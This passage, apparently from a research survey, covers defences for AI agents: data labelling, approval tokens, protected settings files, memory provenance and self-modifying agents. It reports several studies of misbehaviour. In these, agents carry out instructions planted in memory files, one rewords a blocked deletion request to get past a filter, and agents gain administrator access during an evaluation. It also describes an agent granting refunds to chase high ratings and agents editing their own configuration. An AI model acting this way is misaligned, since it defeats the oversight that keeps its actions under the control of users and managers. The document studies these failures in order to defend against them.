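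Fides labels data with who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document and Bob, Cara and Dev may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both. A second label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and anything derived even partly from an untrusted source is labeled untrusted. Before each tool call, Fides can check that untrusted data did not influence a consequential action and that everyone who will receive a message may read its contents. In the office example, the contents of an invoice would keep their label through the exporter and the mailer, so the check on recipients would stop an email to an outsider even if nobody had listed that chain of tools.

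In a simple version of this scheme, once the model reads one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and the checks block most of its actions. Fides therefore hides untrusted content in variables. The main model can have "the contents of email 1" inserted into a message without reading them. If it needs information about the email, it can get a restricted answer, such as yes or no, from a second model with no tools, much as in *L3M*. A policy can then allow the agent to act on that answer but not on a free-form one from the same source.

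Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. A basic agent without checks carried out 152 of the attackers' goals. With the checks on, neither the basic agent nor Fides carried out any. The cost was in the ordinary tasks, shown here for agents using GPT-4o with no attack under way:

| Tasks completed | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
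|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic agent, no checks** | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| **Basic agent, checks on** | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| **Fides, checks on** | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovered much of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the policies already allowed most actions and GPT-4o had trouble with the variables. Using o1, a stronger model, raised Fides from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably handle the variables better. The perfect security result should be treated with some caution, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An organisation setting up labels would have to decide which sources to distrust without knowing where attacks will come from.

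Fides stops explicit flows, in which secret data end up in a message, but not implicit flows, in which a secret affects which action the agent chooses. The calendar assistant's offer of slot 11 is an implicit flow, since the message contains nothing copied from the interview entry. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would cover such flows, but it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

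CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates planning from untrusted data more strictly. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model writes the plan from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model with no tools processes the untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the agent follows but cannot add a step.

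These guarantees can fail when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent coordinates two others, all three protected by CaMeL. The first helper fetches text from a database, and the coordinator correctly treats it as untrusted. The coordinator then includes a summary of the text in its request to the second helper. That helper treats the whole request as coming from its user, so an instruction hidden in the database can change its plan. Each agent follows its own rules, but the record of where the text came from is lost when the coordinator sends its request.

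The remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately, with the data keeping their labels. On a benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually and 0.0% with the new arrangement. The further gain on this benchmark was therefore small. The constructed example is a stronger argument for the change, because an attacker who knew about the gap could deliberately exploit it. Agents completed fewer tasks under the new arrangement, though the drop was smaller for more capable models.

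### AGATE and the cost of matching text

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sits between the model and its tools and tracks where data came from and who authorised each action. It makes decisions with fixed rules instead of a language model. In one of the motivating examples, a written procedure for a maintenance task tells the agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a public record. Reading the file and writing to the record are both routine, but the value is a password-like credential, and publishing it gives it to outsiders.

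In AGATE, authority comes only from the operator's settings or a genuine approval event in the harness. A sentence in a document claiming that the user has already agreed grants no authority. Each approval applies to one exact request, including its recipient and other details, so an agent that changes the recipient needs a new approval. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses. AGATE also keeps a ledger of what the agent's requests would affect, and it sends a second request aimed at the same target back for review even if the wording has changed.

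AGATE tracks data by storing fingerprints of short stretches of the text an agent reads, along with the source. When the agent tries to send something across a protected boundary, AGATE compares the outgoing text with those fingerprints. It can therefore connect a read early in a run with a much later transfer, without needing to interpret the steps in between.

The method is less reliable when text changes. In a test with a simulated mailbox, AGATE blocked a request to delete messages permanently because the request contained text from an untrusted source. The agent then reworded the request, and AGATE allowed it. Zhang and colleagues write that translation and inference can also defeat the matching. Fides would keep its label on a reworded passage because the label depends on what went into the text, not on its wording. This also makes Fides more cautious, since everything the model writes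 after reading untrusted text inherits the label.

Text matching also blocks legitimate work. Six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios triggered refusals, eight in total. Five refusals came from ordinary reuse of a file's contents and two from mistaken file-name matches, while the other correctly applied the configured policy. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result, or how much AGATE slows an agent down.

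They also tested 12 scenarios involving business tools such as refunds and messaging. With 22 tools broadly approved in advance, AGATE issued 28 refusals, 5 over missing authority and 23 over data. With no tools approved in advance, it issued 19, including 11 over authority. These counts show which check intervened under each setting, but not how many attacks AGATE prevented, because one attack can cause several refusals. The tests did not show that some parts of the published design, including the decoding of disguised text, were active.

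Zhang and colleagues want AGATE to reach the same verdict however someone divides a harmful effect into steps. This is the right goal for composition failures, but they acknowledge that their experiments do not show AGATE meets it. The design already has a gap in how it limits spending. Each approval can have its own limit, but AGATE has no budget across approvals, so several small ones can add up to an amount that nobody approved.

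AGATE also depends on the agent being unable to alter its settings, approvals and records. Zhang and colleagues tried to test this, but their test looked for the files in the default location, while the actual system kept them elsewhere. It remains unknown whether the agent could have reached the real files.

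## Agents that can edit the rules that bind them

Every monitor described so far works only if the agent cannot change the monitor's rules. But many agents run on the machine that stores their settings, and a user may have good reason to ask a coding agent to install a tool or adjust a setting.

### One edit that changes every later check

Suppose the harness requires the manager's approval before the assistant emails anyone outside the office. If the manager approves an email by mistake, the mistake affects only that email. But if the assistant has permission to edit the settings file, a single edit can change "ask" to "allow", and every later outside email goes out without approval. The edit itself sends nothing, so it looks harmless to anyone who judges it by its immediate effect.

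The local check on an action a, written earlier as c(a), also depends on the current settings s, so its fuller form is c(a, s). Most actions leave s unchanged. When an allowed edit replaces s with s′, the harness checks every later action with c(a, s′), which may pass actions that c(a, s) would have rejected. Inspecting those later actions won't reveal the problem, because each one complies with the rules in force. A monitor has to catch the edit or keep comparing actions with the original settings.

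MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques includes *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, which covers changes to an agent's system prompt, knowledge sources, connected tools and security controls. MITRE warns that such changes can outlast the agent running at the time and affect every agent that shares the configuration file. Willison (2025) reported in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that a security researcher had found coding agents that could alter their own or each other's settings, and that vendors had responded by restricting each agent's access to its own settings.

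Editing an agent's instructions usually has a weaker effect than editing its permissions. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the harness enforces permission rules, while the prompt and a project's instruction file only influence what the model tries to do. The difference is smaller when a model makes the permission decisions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode also reads the project's instruction file, so a change to that file could affect later checks too.

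### Subject to a policy, never its author

In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) propose that an agent may be subject to a policy but never its author. They define the author as the party whose act makes the policy binding, so an agent may write the text as long as someone else puts it into force.

Lee and Lee study dataspaces, in which organisations share data under contracts that software can check. A provider publishes a policy for its data, other organisations negotiate agreements based on it, and a program called a connector enforces them. An agent could save a small exporter a lot of work by reading its records and drafting the policy. But a customer whose agents the policy will later restrict might have hidden an instruction in those records. Lee and Lee call this the authorship hazard. They examined four published systems in which language models generate policies or the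 vocabularies that policies use. All four evaluations measured the quality of the output, and none included a step for authorising its use.

Surapani and colleagues describe a similar circularity in systems where a model translates a user's request into permissions. If the same model then acts under those permissions, a manipulated prompt could give it extra authority from the start.

Lee and Lee's design prevents the agent from publishing. Let M be the state that publishing changes, which consists of the stored policies and the registry that defines their terms. Let Σ be the set of actions available to the agent, including its moves in a negotiation. Their proposition has four conditions:

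1. Publishing is not in Σ.
2. The publishing service requires an approval token from a separate approval service.
3. No finite sequence of actions from Σ produces such a token.
4. Every agreement uses the policy that the provider has stored at the moment of agreement.

Under these conditions, no sequence of the agent's actions changes M, and every right the agent holds was in M when the agent received it.

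To prove this, consider the agent's actions one at a time. M changes only when someone publishes. The agent can't publish directly (condition 1), and it can't get the publishing service to publish for it because it never has a token (conditions 2 and 3). No action by the agent changes M, so no sequence of its actions does either. The agent gains rights only through agreements, and each agreement copies a policy already in M (condition 4).

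No algorithm can decide, for every set of rules, whether a forbidden right can arise. Lee and Lee call their proposition "shallow by design" because it avoids this problem by removing the operation that changes rights, which makes the answer immediate. Kubernetes instead keeps the operation and limits what it can grant.

The security therefore depends on whether the conditions hold. Lee and Lee tested the fourth condition in twelve negotiations on a test version of the connector software. Some requests were for wider rights than the provider had published, but those rights were never granted. All three completed agreements matched the provider's stored policy. They ran no experiments on the other three conditions, which assume that no agent can reach or compromise the approval service. That assumption can fail. In a July 2026 incident they discuss, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents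 under evaluation gained administrator access to a package server they were supposed to use only for installing software.

### Drafting what a human approves

The proposition covers only the agent's own actions. If the agent drafts a policy and a person publishes it, M changes even though all four conditions still hold.

Lee and Lee used a sample agreement about certificates of origin, a type of trade document, to test how much such a draft could change. The agreement sorts the fields into public facts, such as the country of origin; commercial quantities, such as gross weight; and identities, such as the exporter's name. A customer's agent may read the first two classes for customs clearance, and software must remove identities before the data reach the agent. Lee and Lee set a list of 90 single edits before the experiment. They then compared how the rules treated 344,512 possible requests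 before and after each edit. Without review, 75 of the 90 edits changed what the agreement authorised, weakened a duty, or both.

Six of these edits changed no policy text. Each moved one identity field into a lower class, for example by relabelling the consignee (the recipient of the goods) as a public fact. Relabelling a field as public allowed 80 requests that the agreement had denied. The duty to remove identities still applied, but to two fields instead of three, and nothing recorded the change. A program that compares the old and new policy text will therefore pass all six edits. System Z had the same weakness, because its rules stayed fixed while its labels changed.

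Lee and Lee propose treating every label change as a policy change and sending it to review. This includes changes that seem to tighten protection, because a prohibition might name only the field's old class and so no longer apply. The proposal would catch all six edits, but it requires a central registry of labels, which they have modelled and not yet built.

The other 84 edits changed the policy text, and 69 of them had an effect. Lee and Lee's program flags a draft for closer review if it meets any of six conditions, such as adding a permission. Three of the conditions can be read in two ways. "Removes a prohibition or duty", for instance, could mean only deleting one, or could include weakening it. The last two columns below count the edits with an effect that a check of policy text missed:

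| Type of edit | Tried | Had an effect | Missed, narrow reading | Missed, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Add a permission** | 15 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| **Widen a constraint** | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Remove or narrow a prohibition** | 24 | 19 | 18 | 0 |
| **Remove or weaken a duty** | 13 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| **Change who the rule covers** | 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| **Relax a limit on delegation** | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
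| **Relabel a field only** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

On the narrow reading, the conditions missed 33 of the 69 effective edits to policy text and flagged two of the 15 edits that had no effect. On the broad reading, they missed no effective edits but flagged all 15 of the others. The broad reading seems clearly better for security, though each unnecessary flag takes up a reviewer's time.

These counts are exact for this list of edits, but they don't measure how often an agent would draft such edits. Flagged drafts go to two human reviewers, and the experiment did not measure how often they would catch the problem. Lee and Lee also tested each edit alone, so they would not have found edits that matter only in combination. They acknowledge that their design does not address forbidden outcomes built from permitted actions, and they think this threat probably matters most.

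Each approval covers one exact text. The approval token contains a fingerprint of the draft, so publication fails if anyone alters the draft after approval. The token also works only once and soon expires. These measures don't help if the reviewer's screen shows something different from what the policy software reads, a problem Lee and Lee leave unsolved.

The larger cost is reviewers' time. Suppose N organisations each submit λ drafts per period. A share π of the drafts are first publications, which always need closer review, and the program flags a share e of the rest. K reviewers who can each handle C drafts per period will keep up only if:

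Nλ[π + (1 − π)e] ≤ KC

Lee and Lee set C at 20 and e at 0.71, and found that a central team needs one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations. The figure is 20 if each organisation submits one draft per period and all drafts are first publications. It is 138 if each submits one draft every five periods and 5% are first publications.

The value of e comes from an earlier set of 380 drafts, about three quarters of which were attacks, so it is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. If 90% of drafts were harmless and a tenth of those changed a label, e would be about 0.17 under Lee and Lee's model. By the same formula, one approver could then serve about 470 organisations at the lowest submission rate. But these figures are based on the narrow reading of the conditions, and nobody has measured the workload under the broad one.

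Organisations could also review their own drafts and send only label changes to the central team. If each organisation submitted 0.6 drafts per period and 2% of drafts were label changes, three central approvers could serve 5,000 organisations. If the share were 21%, as in the earlier set, they could serve fewer than 500.

### Tying permission to a fingerprint of the agent

A system can also suspend an agent's permissions whenever the agent's instructions, model, tools or memory change. Surapani and colleagues describe this approach, configuration attestation. The harness computes a hash of these components, which is a short string that almost certainly changes if even one character of the data changes. The agent's credentials carry the approved hash. If the current hash no longer matches, the credentials stop working until someone authorises the agent again.

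Each weekly addition to the office assistant's tool list would change the list's hash, so the manager would have to decide whether the assistant should go from ten tools to eleven. But an edit to the shared catalogue would change the hash only if the manager had included the catalogue in it.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) puts a hash of the agent's complete tool configuration in its certificate, and a basic verification takes about 97 microseconds. Deciding what the hash should cover is harder than checking it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that checks the model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt just before the model runs. The system does not check program files or the host machine, or recheck agents in other organisations that later receive the request. *KYA* (2026) hashes 18 fields that affect an agent's policy and asks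 an operator to review any change. It excludes changes in the provider's model behaviour, the tools' environment and the documents the agent searches.

In tests that ran for up to 77 days, *ProbeID* (2026) found seven tools whose results changed even though the recorded version of every server stayed the same. A hash of the version numbers would have missed these changes, though they may have been harmless.

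Written instructions are also difficult to check with a hash, because correcting a typing error and deleting the word "not" both change it, and the new hash doesn't show whether the meaning changed. If the manager rewrites "Keep invoices in the office" as "Do not send invoices outside the office", the assistant loses its credentials even though the rule is the same. Surapani and colleagues recognise that a system must hash natural-language content meaningfully, but they don't specify how. Comparing meanings would probably require another language model, which could make mistakes or be manipulated.

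The problem is worse for agents with a memory they are supposed to update. An assistant that saves ten notes a day would need ten new authorisations a day, and the manager would soon stop reading them. Leaving memory out of the hash avoids the interruptions but allows a harmful note to pass unnoticed. As a compromise, *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes recording memory updates in a chain of hashes that links each one to the operation that authorised it. Anyone who inserts, deletes or alters an entry outside that process breaks the chain. The agent can keep writing notes and an auditor can trace them, but a mistaken note saved through the approved process does not break the chain.

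Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that an agent sometimes needs new authorisation even when it hasn't changed, and that some changes should not require it. A coding agent needs more authority when it moves from testing a change to publishing it, even if its model, harness and tools stay the same. A new model, however, may leave the agent's possible effects unchanged. They propose that each grant of permission list the kinds of change under which it stays valid. Any other change would suspend the grant before the agent's next protected action. For example, the manager might let the assistant keep its permissions when ordinary notes are added, but not when a new tool or helper agent is. Something still has to classify each change, and an important change can look harmless, as Lee and Lee's relabelled fields show.

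A matching hash also doesn't prove that an agent still has permission. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, point out that the hash would still match if someone installed the same approved software twice, or restored it after its owner had revoked its permissions. They also require evidence from at least one certifier outside the agent's control before a new version can take over. Several certifiers with different names would not be enough if the agent controlled them all.

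### Settings that coding agents cannot freely change

Commercial coding agents protect certain files. The files Claude Code protects include most of its own settings folder, the files that configure outside tools, and the stored copy of an organisation's managed settings. Ordinary "allow" rules in a settings file can't approve changes to protected files in advance, because the harness checks whether a file is protected before it applies those rules.

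According to Anthropic, the mode determines what happens when the agent tries to change a protected file. The user decides in some modes, but the classifier normally decides in auto mode, which is now the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. By default, the classifier also blocks the agent from launching another agent that runs without human approval or a sandbox. A separate bypass mode skips permission checks and lets the agent change protected files immediately. Anthropic advises using that mode only in isolated environments, and administrators can disable it. A project's settings files cannot start a session in auto or bypass mode, so a downloaded project cannot weaken the checks this way.

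OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs commands in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. By default, it can write to the current project but not to the `.git`, `.agents` or `.codex` folders inside it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The same limits apply to programs the agent starts. A full-access mode removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts, and OpenAI does not recommend it.

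Unlike a prompt or a classifier, a read-only folder doesn't require anyone to judge each edit correctly, but it prevents the agent from helping users with its own setup. Both vendors' lists leave out files that act as rules only in a particular workplace, so the manager would have to protect the office's catalogue of tools separately.

### Approval fatigue

People tend to stop reading prompts that appear too often. OpenAI says its sandbox reduces this approval fatigue because routine work can proceed within a boundary the user has already approved. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company applies the same principle when it uses Codex itself, letting low-risk everyday actions proceed and stopping riskier ones for review. Zhang and Zhang see a similar trade-off in permissions generally, where broad permissions pass excess authority to later versions of an agent and narrow ones bring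 back the repeated prompts.

Asking the user to approve rule changes is a good use of their limited attention, because these changes should be rare and each one affects many later actions. Suppose the assistant takes 200 actions a day and needs one rule change a week. Asking about every action would produce 1,000 prompts in a five-day week, while asking only about rule changes would produce one. Surapani and colleagues also include permission changes among the high-consequence actions that need the owner's fresh approval. They recommend showing the owner the operation, its target, the data involved and the sources that influenced the request. They consider how often to ask an open problem, since too many prompts lead people to approve automatically, and with too few, the prompt may come after an irreversible step.

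People may still carelessly approve a permission prompt in the middle of a task, as most testers did in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands. Software can review requests without getting tired. Codex has an optional reviewer agent that checks requests for risks such as lasting damage to security, and Codex does not run the action if the review fails or times out. But Anthropic warns that its auto mode does not guarantee safety, and an automatic reviewer could miss a harmful change of label, as a person could.

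A single approval can also permit any number of rule changes. When Claude Code asks to edit a file in a project's settings folder, it may offer to allow all such edits for the rest of the session. For the most important settings, it is probably safer to require the manager to make the change somewhere the agent cannot reach than to allow approval within the session.

Claude Code normally exempts the agent's own memory notes from protection, although they feed into later sessions. Asking the user to approve every note would probably make the feature too annoying to use.

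## Memories and skills that become standing instructions

Few systems guard an agent's notes as closely as its settings, though notes can shape just as many later actions. The model reads a note before deciding what to do and may treat something recorded about one occasion as general guidance, even though the note itself holds no permissions and runs no code.

### How a note reaches later decisions

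Stored text reaches the model again in several ways. The harness loads some files at the start of every session, such as the instruction files CLAUDE.md in Claude Code and AGENTS.md in Codex. Other notes stay in storage until the agent opens them or a search matches them to the current task. An agent with a library of skills picks one that seems to fit the task and follows its steps.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the agent's response as:

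y = π([x; M(x)])

Here x is the task, M(x) is the set of stored items retrieved for it, and π is the model, which stays the same. The brackets mean the model receives the task and the stored items together. Anyone who can write to the memory M can influence the response y whenever an item they wrote is retrieved, and an item that the harness loads every time can influence every response.

Permission to write notes is therefore permission to influence every action the agent can take. A note can't add a tool or override a "deny" rule, but it can change how the agent uses every tool it has, including tools the manager approves later. Suppose a supplier loses its records in March, and the manager asks the office assistant to send last year's invoices to the supplier's accountant. The assistant saves a note that accountants find copies of past invoices helpful. In June, it follows that note when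 emailing a payment reminder to a different accountant and attaches the whole invoice folder. The note was true, and the harness allowed the assistant to write it, read the folder and send the email.

Chen and colleagues give a milder example, in which three notes record that a user prefers short answers on a particular project. If the agent condenses the notes and leaves out the project, the user seems to prefer short answers everywhere. If the agent also leaves out any uncertainty in the notes, a tentative observation becomes a rule.

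### Harmful instructions already in memory

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do once a harmful instruction is in their files. They built a workspace containing a fictional software engineer's coding projects and personal finances, and ran Claude Code and Codex in it with two models each. One planted instruction was to expose a private key, another was to install an outdated package with known vulnerabilities, and a third was to promote a particular credit card. The user mentioned none of these things in their requests.

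The first three result columns below show how often the agent carried out the instruction in a single session, over ten trials. The last column comes from a separate test of three consecutive sessions and shows how often the instruction was still in the memory files at the end, averaged over the three goals.

| Model | Exposed key | Installed package | Promoted card | Instruction remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
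| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 80% | 100% | 10% | 86.7% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 0% | 90% | 0% | 96.7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50.0% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0% | 80% | 100% | 73.3% |

A result of 0% in ten trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. The goals also aren't directly comparable, because the key instruction was in a file that the harness loads automatically, while the other two were in separate files that the agent had to choose to open.

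Models that refused an instruction often left it in place. Opus treated the credit card rule as suspicious, ignored it and offered to delete it, but usually didn't edit the file. Such caution about editing a user's files is reasonable, but a later session with a weaker model would read the same rule. The Codex models more often deleted the instruction about the key, and some added a rule against exposing secrets. Permission to edit its memory can therefore also help an agent remove harmful instructions and add safer ones.

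GPT-5.2 never installed the package in the single-session test, but in one case it moved the instruction into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, and told the user to install the package. This case would count as a successful defence if only harmful actions were counted, even though the instruction had gained authority.

In the three-session test, Haiku exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of final ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the code Haiku wrote in the first session, which acted as a second memory by making the harmful lines look like established practice.

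The study measures the damage after an instruction has reached memory, but does not show how often instructions get there. In early attempts, Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to make the agents write outside instructions into their own memory files. A user could still add such instructions by copying a shared configuration from a public repository.

### Safety lost through ordinary work

Memory can also make an agent less safe when nobody has planted anything in it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that drifts in unintended and sometimes harmful directions. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B complete three rounds of software repairs and save the strategies it learned, then asked it for harmful code. With the saved strategies available, it refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4%, and its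 rate of successful harmful responses rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable but permitted refund and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a general way to earn high ratings. Each check used only ten test queries, so the simulation illustrates this mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

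In another test, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models memories in which a shortcut had always earned good feedback, then presented a case where the shortcut would do harm. The models took the harmful action 71.8% of the time on average, and never took it without the memories.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models before and after they gathered experience from harmless web and household tasks. On three safety benchmarks, the share of harmful tasks the agents carried out rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 23% on one web benchmark. Individually harmless notes also had a cumulative effect, since GPT-4o became less safe when it retrieved more of them at a time.

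Longer prompts might have explained the decline, so the researchers replaced the retrieved notes with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful web tasks without notes, 51% with them and 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the notes evidently mattered, and they mostly described how to complete tasks and seldom covered when to refuse one.

Part of the increase probably comes from greater competence rather than less caution. In some cases, the notes only corrected the agent's formatting, which let it finish a harmful task it had previously failed. This was the main cause in 38.9% of the cases where Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from safe to unsafe on the household benchmark, but in only 9.1% on the web benchmark. The user faces the added risk either way, but reminding an agent to be careful would do little to reduce the part that comes from competence.

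### What should travel with a memory

Chen and colleagues follow a memory through its life. An agent writes it, may condense it, activates it in later tasks, revises it and eventually retires it. The agent may also copy it to another agent or turn it into a skill. The conditions that made the original acceptable should stay attached throughout. For the assistant's note about the accountant, they might be:

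| Attribute | What the note should carry |
|---|---|
| **Provenance** | The manager's request in March |
| **Authority** | Describes a past event; does not authorise sending anything |
| **Scope** | One supplier and one request |
| **Privacy** | Only that supplier's accountant may receive the invoices |
| **Recoverability** | Links to any summary or skill made from the note |

The assistant should record these conditions when it writes the note. When a search retrieves the note in June, the harness should check them again, because a good match shows only that the note is relevant, not what it may authorise. The assistant could then use the note to recall what happened in March without letting it determine who gets an attachment.

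When an agent revises a stored preference, the outdated version can come back into effect. If a user who normally wants automatic reminders asks to pause them during a trip, the agent needs to store the dates with the change. Otherwise, a later search might find the old preference and restart the reminders too early. A retired note no longer affects decisions, though the system may keep it for an audit. Retiring a note also has to include retiring whatever the agent derived from it.

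Turning a note into a skill is a bigger step than saving the note, because a skill tells the agent how to act. Chen and colleagues argue that a good result shows only that an approach worked in one case, and does not authorise the agent to use it everywhere. The refund agent treated one good result as permission to use its approach everywhere.

### Adding up the risk from fifty skills

As a library of skills grows, its owner may want a single figure for the total risk. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, suggest two. Let pᵢ be the probability that skill i causes a violation. If k skills fail independently, the probability that at least one causes a violation is:

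R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₖ)

Fifty skills with a 1% risk each give 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. This figure approaches 100% as the library grows, so Leshin and colleagues also weight each skill by nᵢ, the number of times the agent used it, with N as the total number of uses:

R = 1 − [(1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × ⋯ × (1 − pₖ)^nₖ]^(1/N)

If every skill has a 1% risk, this version gives 1%, however many skills there are and however often the agent uses them.

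The two formulas measure different risks. The 39% is the chance that something in the library causes a violation, which matters to a manager deciding whether to let the library grow. The 1% is a kind of average risk per use, which is better for comparing agents with libraries of different sizes. It is a poor measure of risk over many uses. If each use carries a 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation in 200 uses is about 87%.

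The weighted figure can also hide a dangerous skill that the agent rarely uses. Suppose one of the fifty skills has a 50% risk but accounts for only one use in 1,000. The weighted risk rises from 1% to about 1.05%, while the first formula gives about 69%.

Both formulas assume that skills fail independently, but skills share a model and often a memory, so one bad note could affect many of them. Without that assumption, the total risk from fifty 1% risks could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. The formulas also leave out risks that come from combining skills, such as one that reads invoices and another that sends mail. Leshin and colleagues call their formulas heuristics, and the individual probabilities still need to be calibrated against agents' behavior.

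### What the remedies prevent and cost

Provenance labels can stop a summary from gaining authority that its source never had. Chen and colleagues describe AuthMem-Bench, a benchmark that pairs histories that contain the same claim from two sources, only one of which permits a later action. Stating the source in ordinary language reduced unauthorised actions but did not eliminate them. In one setup, structured authority labels reduced the rate of unauthorised actions from 16.9% to 0.0% over 350 pairs, while success on authorised tasks stayed at about 40%. However, something has to assign the labels correctly, and they don't help when a trusted source is wrong.

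Separating facts from instructions is harder. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%, and harmful shortcuts in the other test fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. This remedy is easy to apply, but it relies on the same model that misapplied the memories. Gadgil and colleagues suggest separate tiers of memory, so that low-trust files can supply facts but cannot override safety rules. But facts can still steer an agent. In another benchmark that Chen and colleagues discuss, true personal details made harmful requests seem legitimate. A user's preference is also both a fact and an instruction, so a strict separation would stop the agent from learning how the user likes things done.

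A manager has far less to review if notes are checked only when they are about to become rules. Software can help with the sorting. Leshin and colleagues trained a simple model to classify edits to a skill file by whether they made the agent more or less inclined to seek sensitive data. It was right on 91.2% of 68 edits, compared with 63.2% for keyword rules and 100% for GPT-5.4. The simple model is fast and always gives the same edit the same score. But the researchers wrote the edits to change this one trait clearly, so the test doesn't show how any of the methods would handle disguised changes or the routine edits that make up most of an agent's history.

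A reviewer also needs to see the rest of the library. Chen and colleagues describe an attack called ColluSkill, which spreads a harmful procedure across several skills that each look incomplete. They also describe a defence called ChainGuard, which checks a new skill together with those already installed. Which experience the agent keeps also matters. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, storing refusals of harmful tasks prevented most of the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

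Expiry limits how long a mistaken note can do harm. If the note about the accountant had expired at the end of March, it could not have influenced the reminder in June. Expiry also keeps memory small, which may help, given what happened when GPT-4o retrieved more notes. But it removes useful lessons too, and can remove a safety rule. Retiring skills for poor performance instead of age avoids some of this loss, though the agent must first use a bad skill often enough to reveal the problem.

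Rollback restores an earlier version of an agent's memory, but it can miss what the agent has since derived from the bad version. Chen and colleagues cite an attack in which 80% of the harmful effects carried by a skill persisted after the original records were deleted. In another experiment, agents imitated planted skills and saved their own versions. After researchers removed all eight originals, an agent using Qwen3 was still writing and storing copies in 68% of its tasks by the fifth round, while agents using two other models stopped immediately.

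A system can trace such copies only if it recorded them as the agent made them, and those records must cover more than the memory folder. The code that made Haiku less suspicious in its final session was in an ordinary project file, so restoring the agent's notes would not have changed it.

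## Agents that change their own code or model weights

Some agents rewrite the program that runs them or the weights of the model inside it. Each change may be only a few lines long and pass a test. But later versions inherit every accepted edit, including any that affect how the system tests and selects versions.

### Propose, test and keep

In theory, a self-improving program could accept a change only after proving that the change helps. Jürgen Schmidhuber called such a program a Gödel machine. Nobody can produce these proofs for most changes to real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, relied on tests instead. Their system begins with one coding agent that can run commands and edit files. The language model stays the same throughout, and only the agent's code changes. Each round has four steps:

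1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

The archive keeps weak agents as well as strong ones, because a change that lowers the score may lead to better changes later. Two of the changes that led to the best agent had lowered the score. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, up from 20% for the original. In a comparison run, the original agent, not its improved descendants, made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off.

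Much of that progress came from small edits that later agents inherited. The original agent could change an existing file only by overwriting all of it. One descendant gained a tool that replaced a single passage and made no change if the passage appeared more than once. Many later improvements built on that agent, so its descendants would also have inherited any flaw in the tool.

Other systems have extended the idea. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descent is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to turn test logs into proposals, but HyperAgents, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), lets the agent edit that procedure. In the main experiments, the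 agents still could not change how the system selected parents or evaluated new agents.

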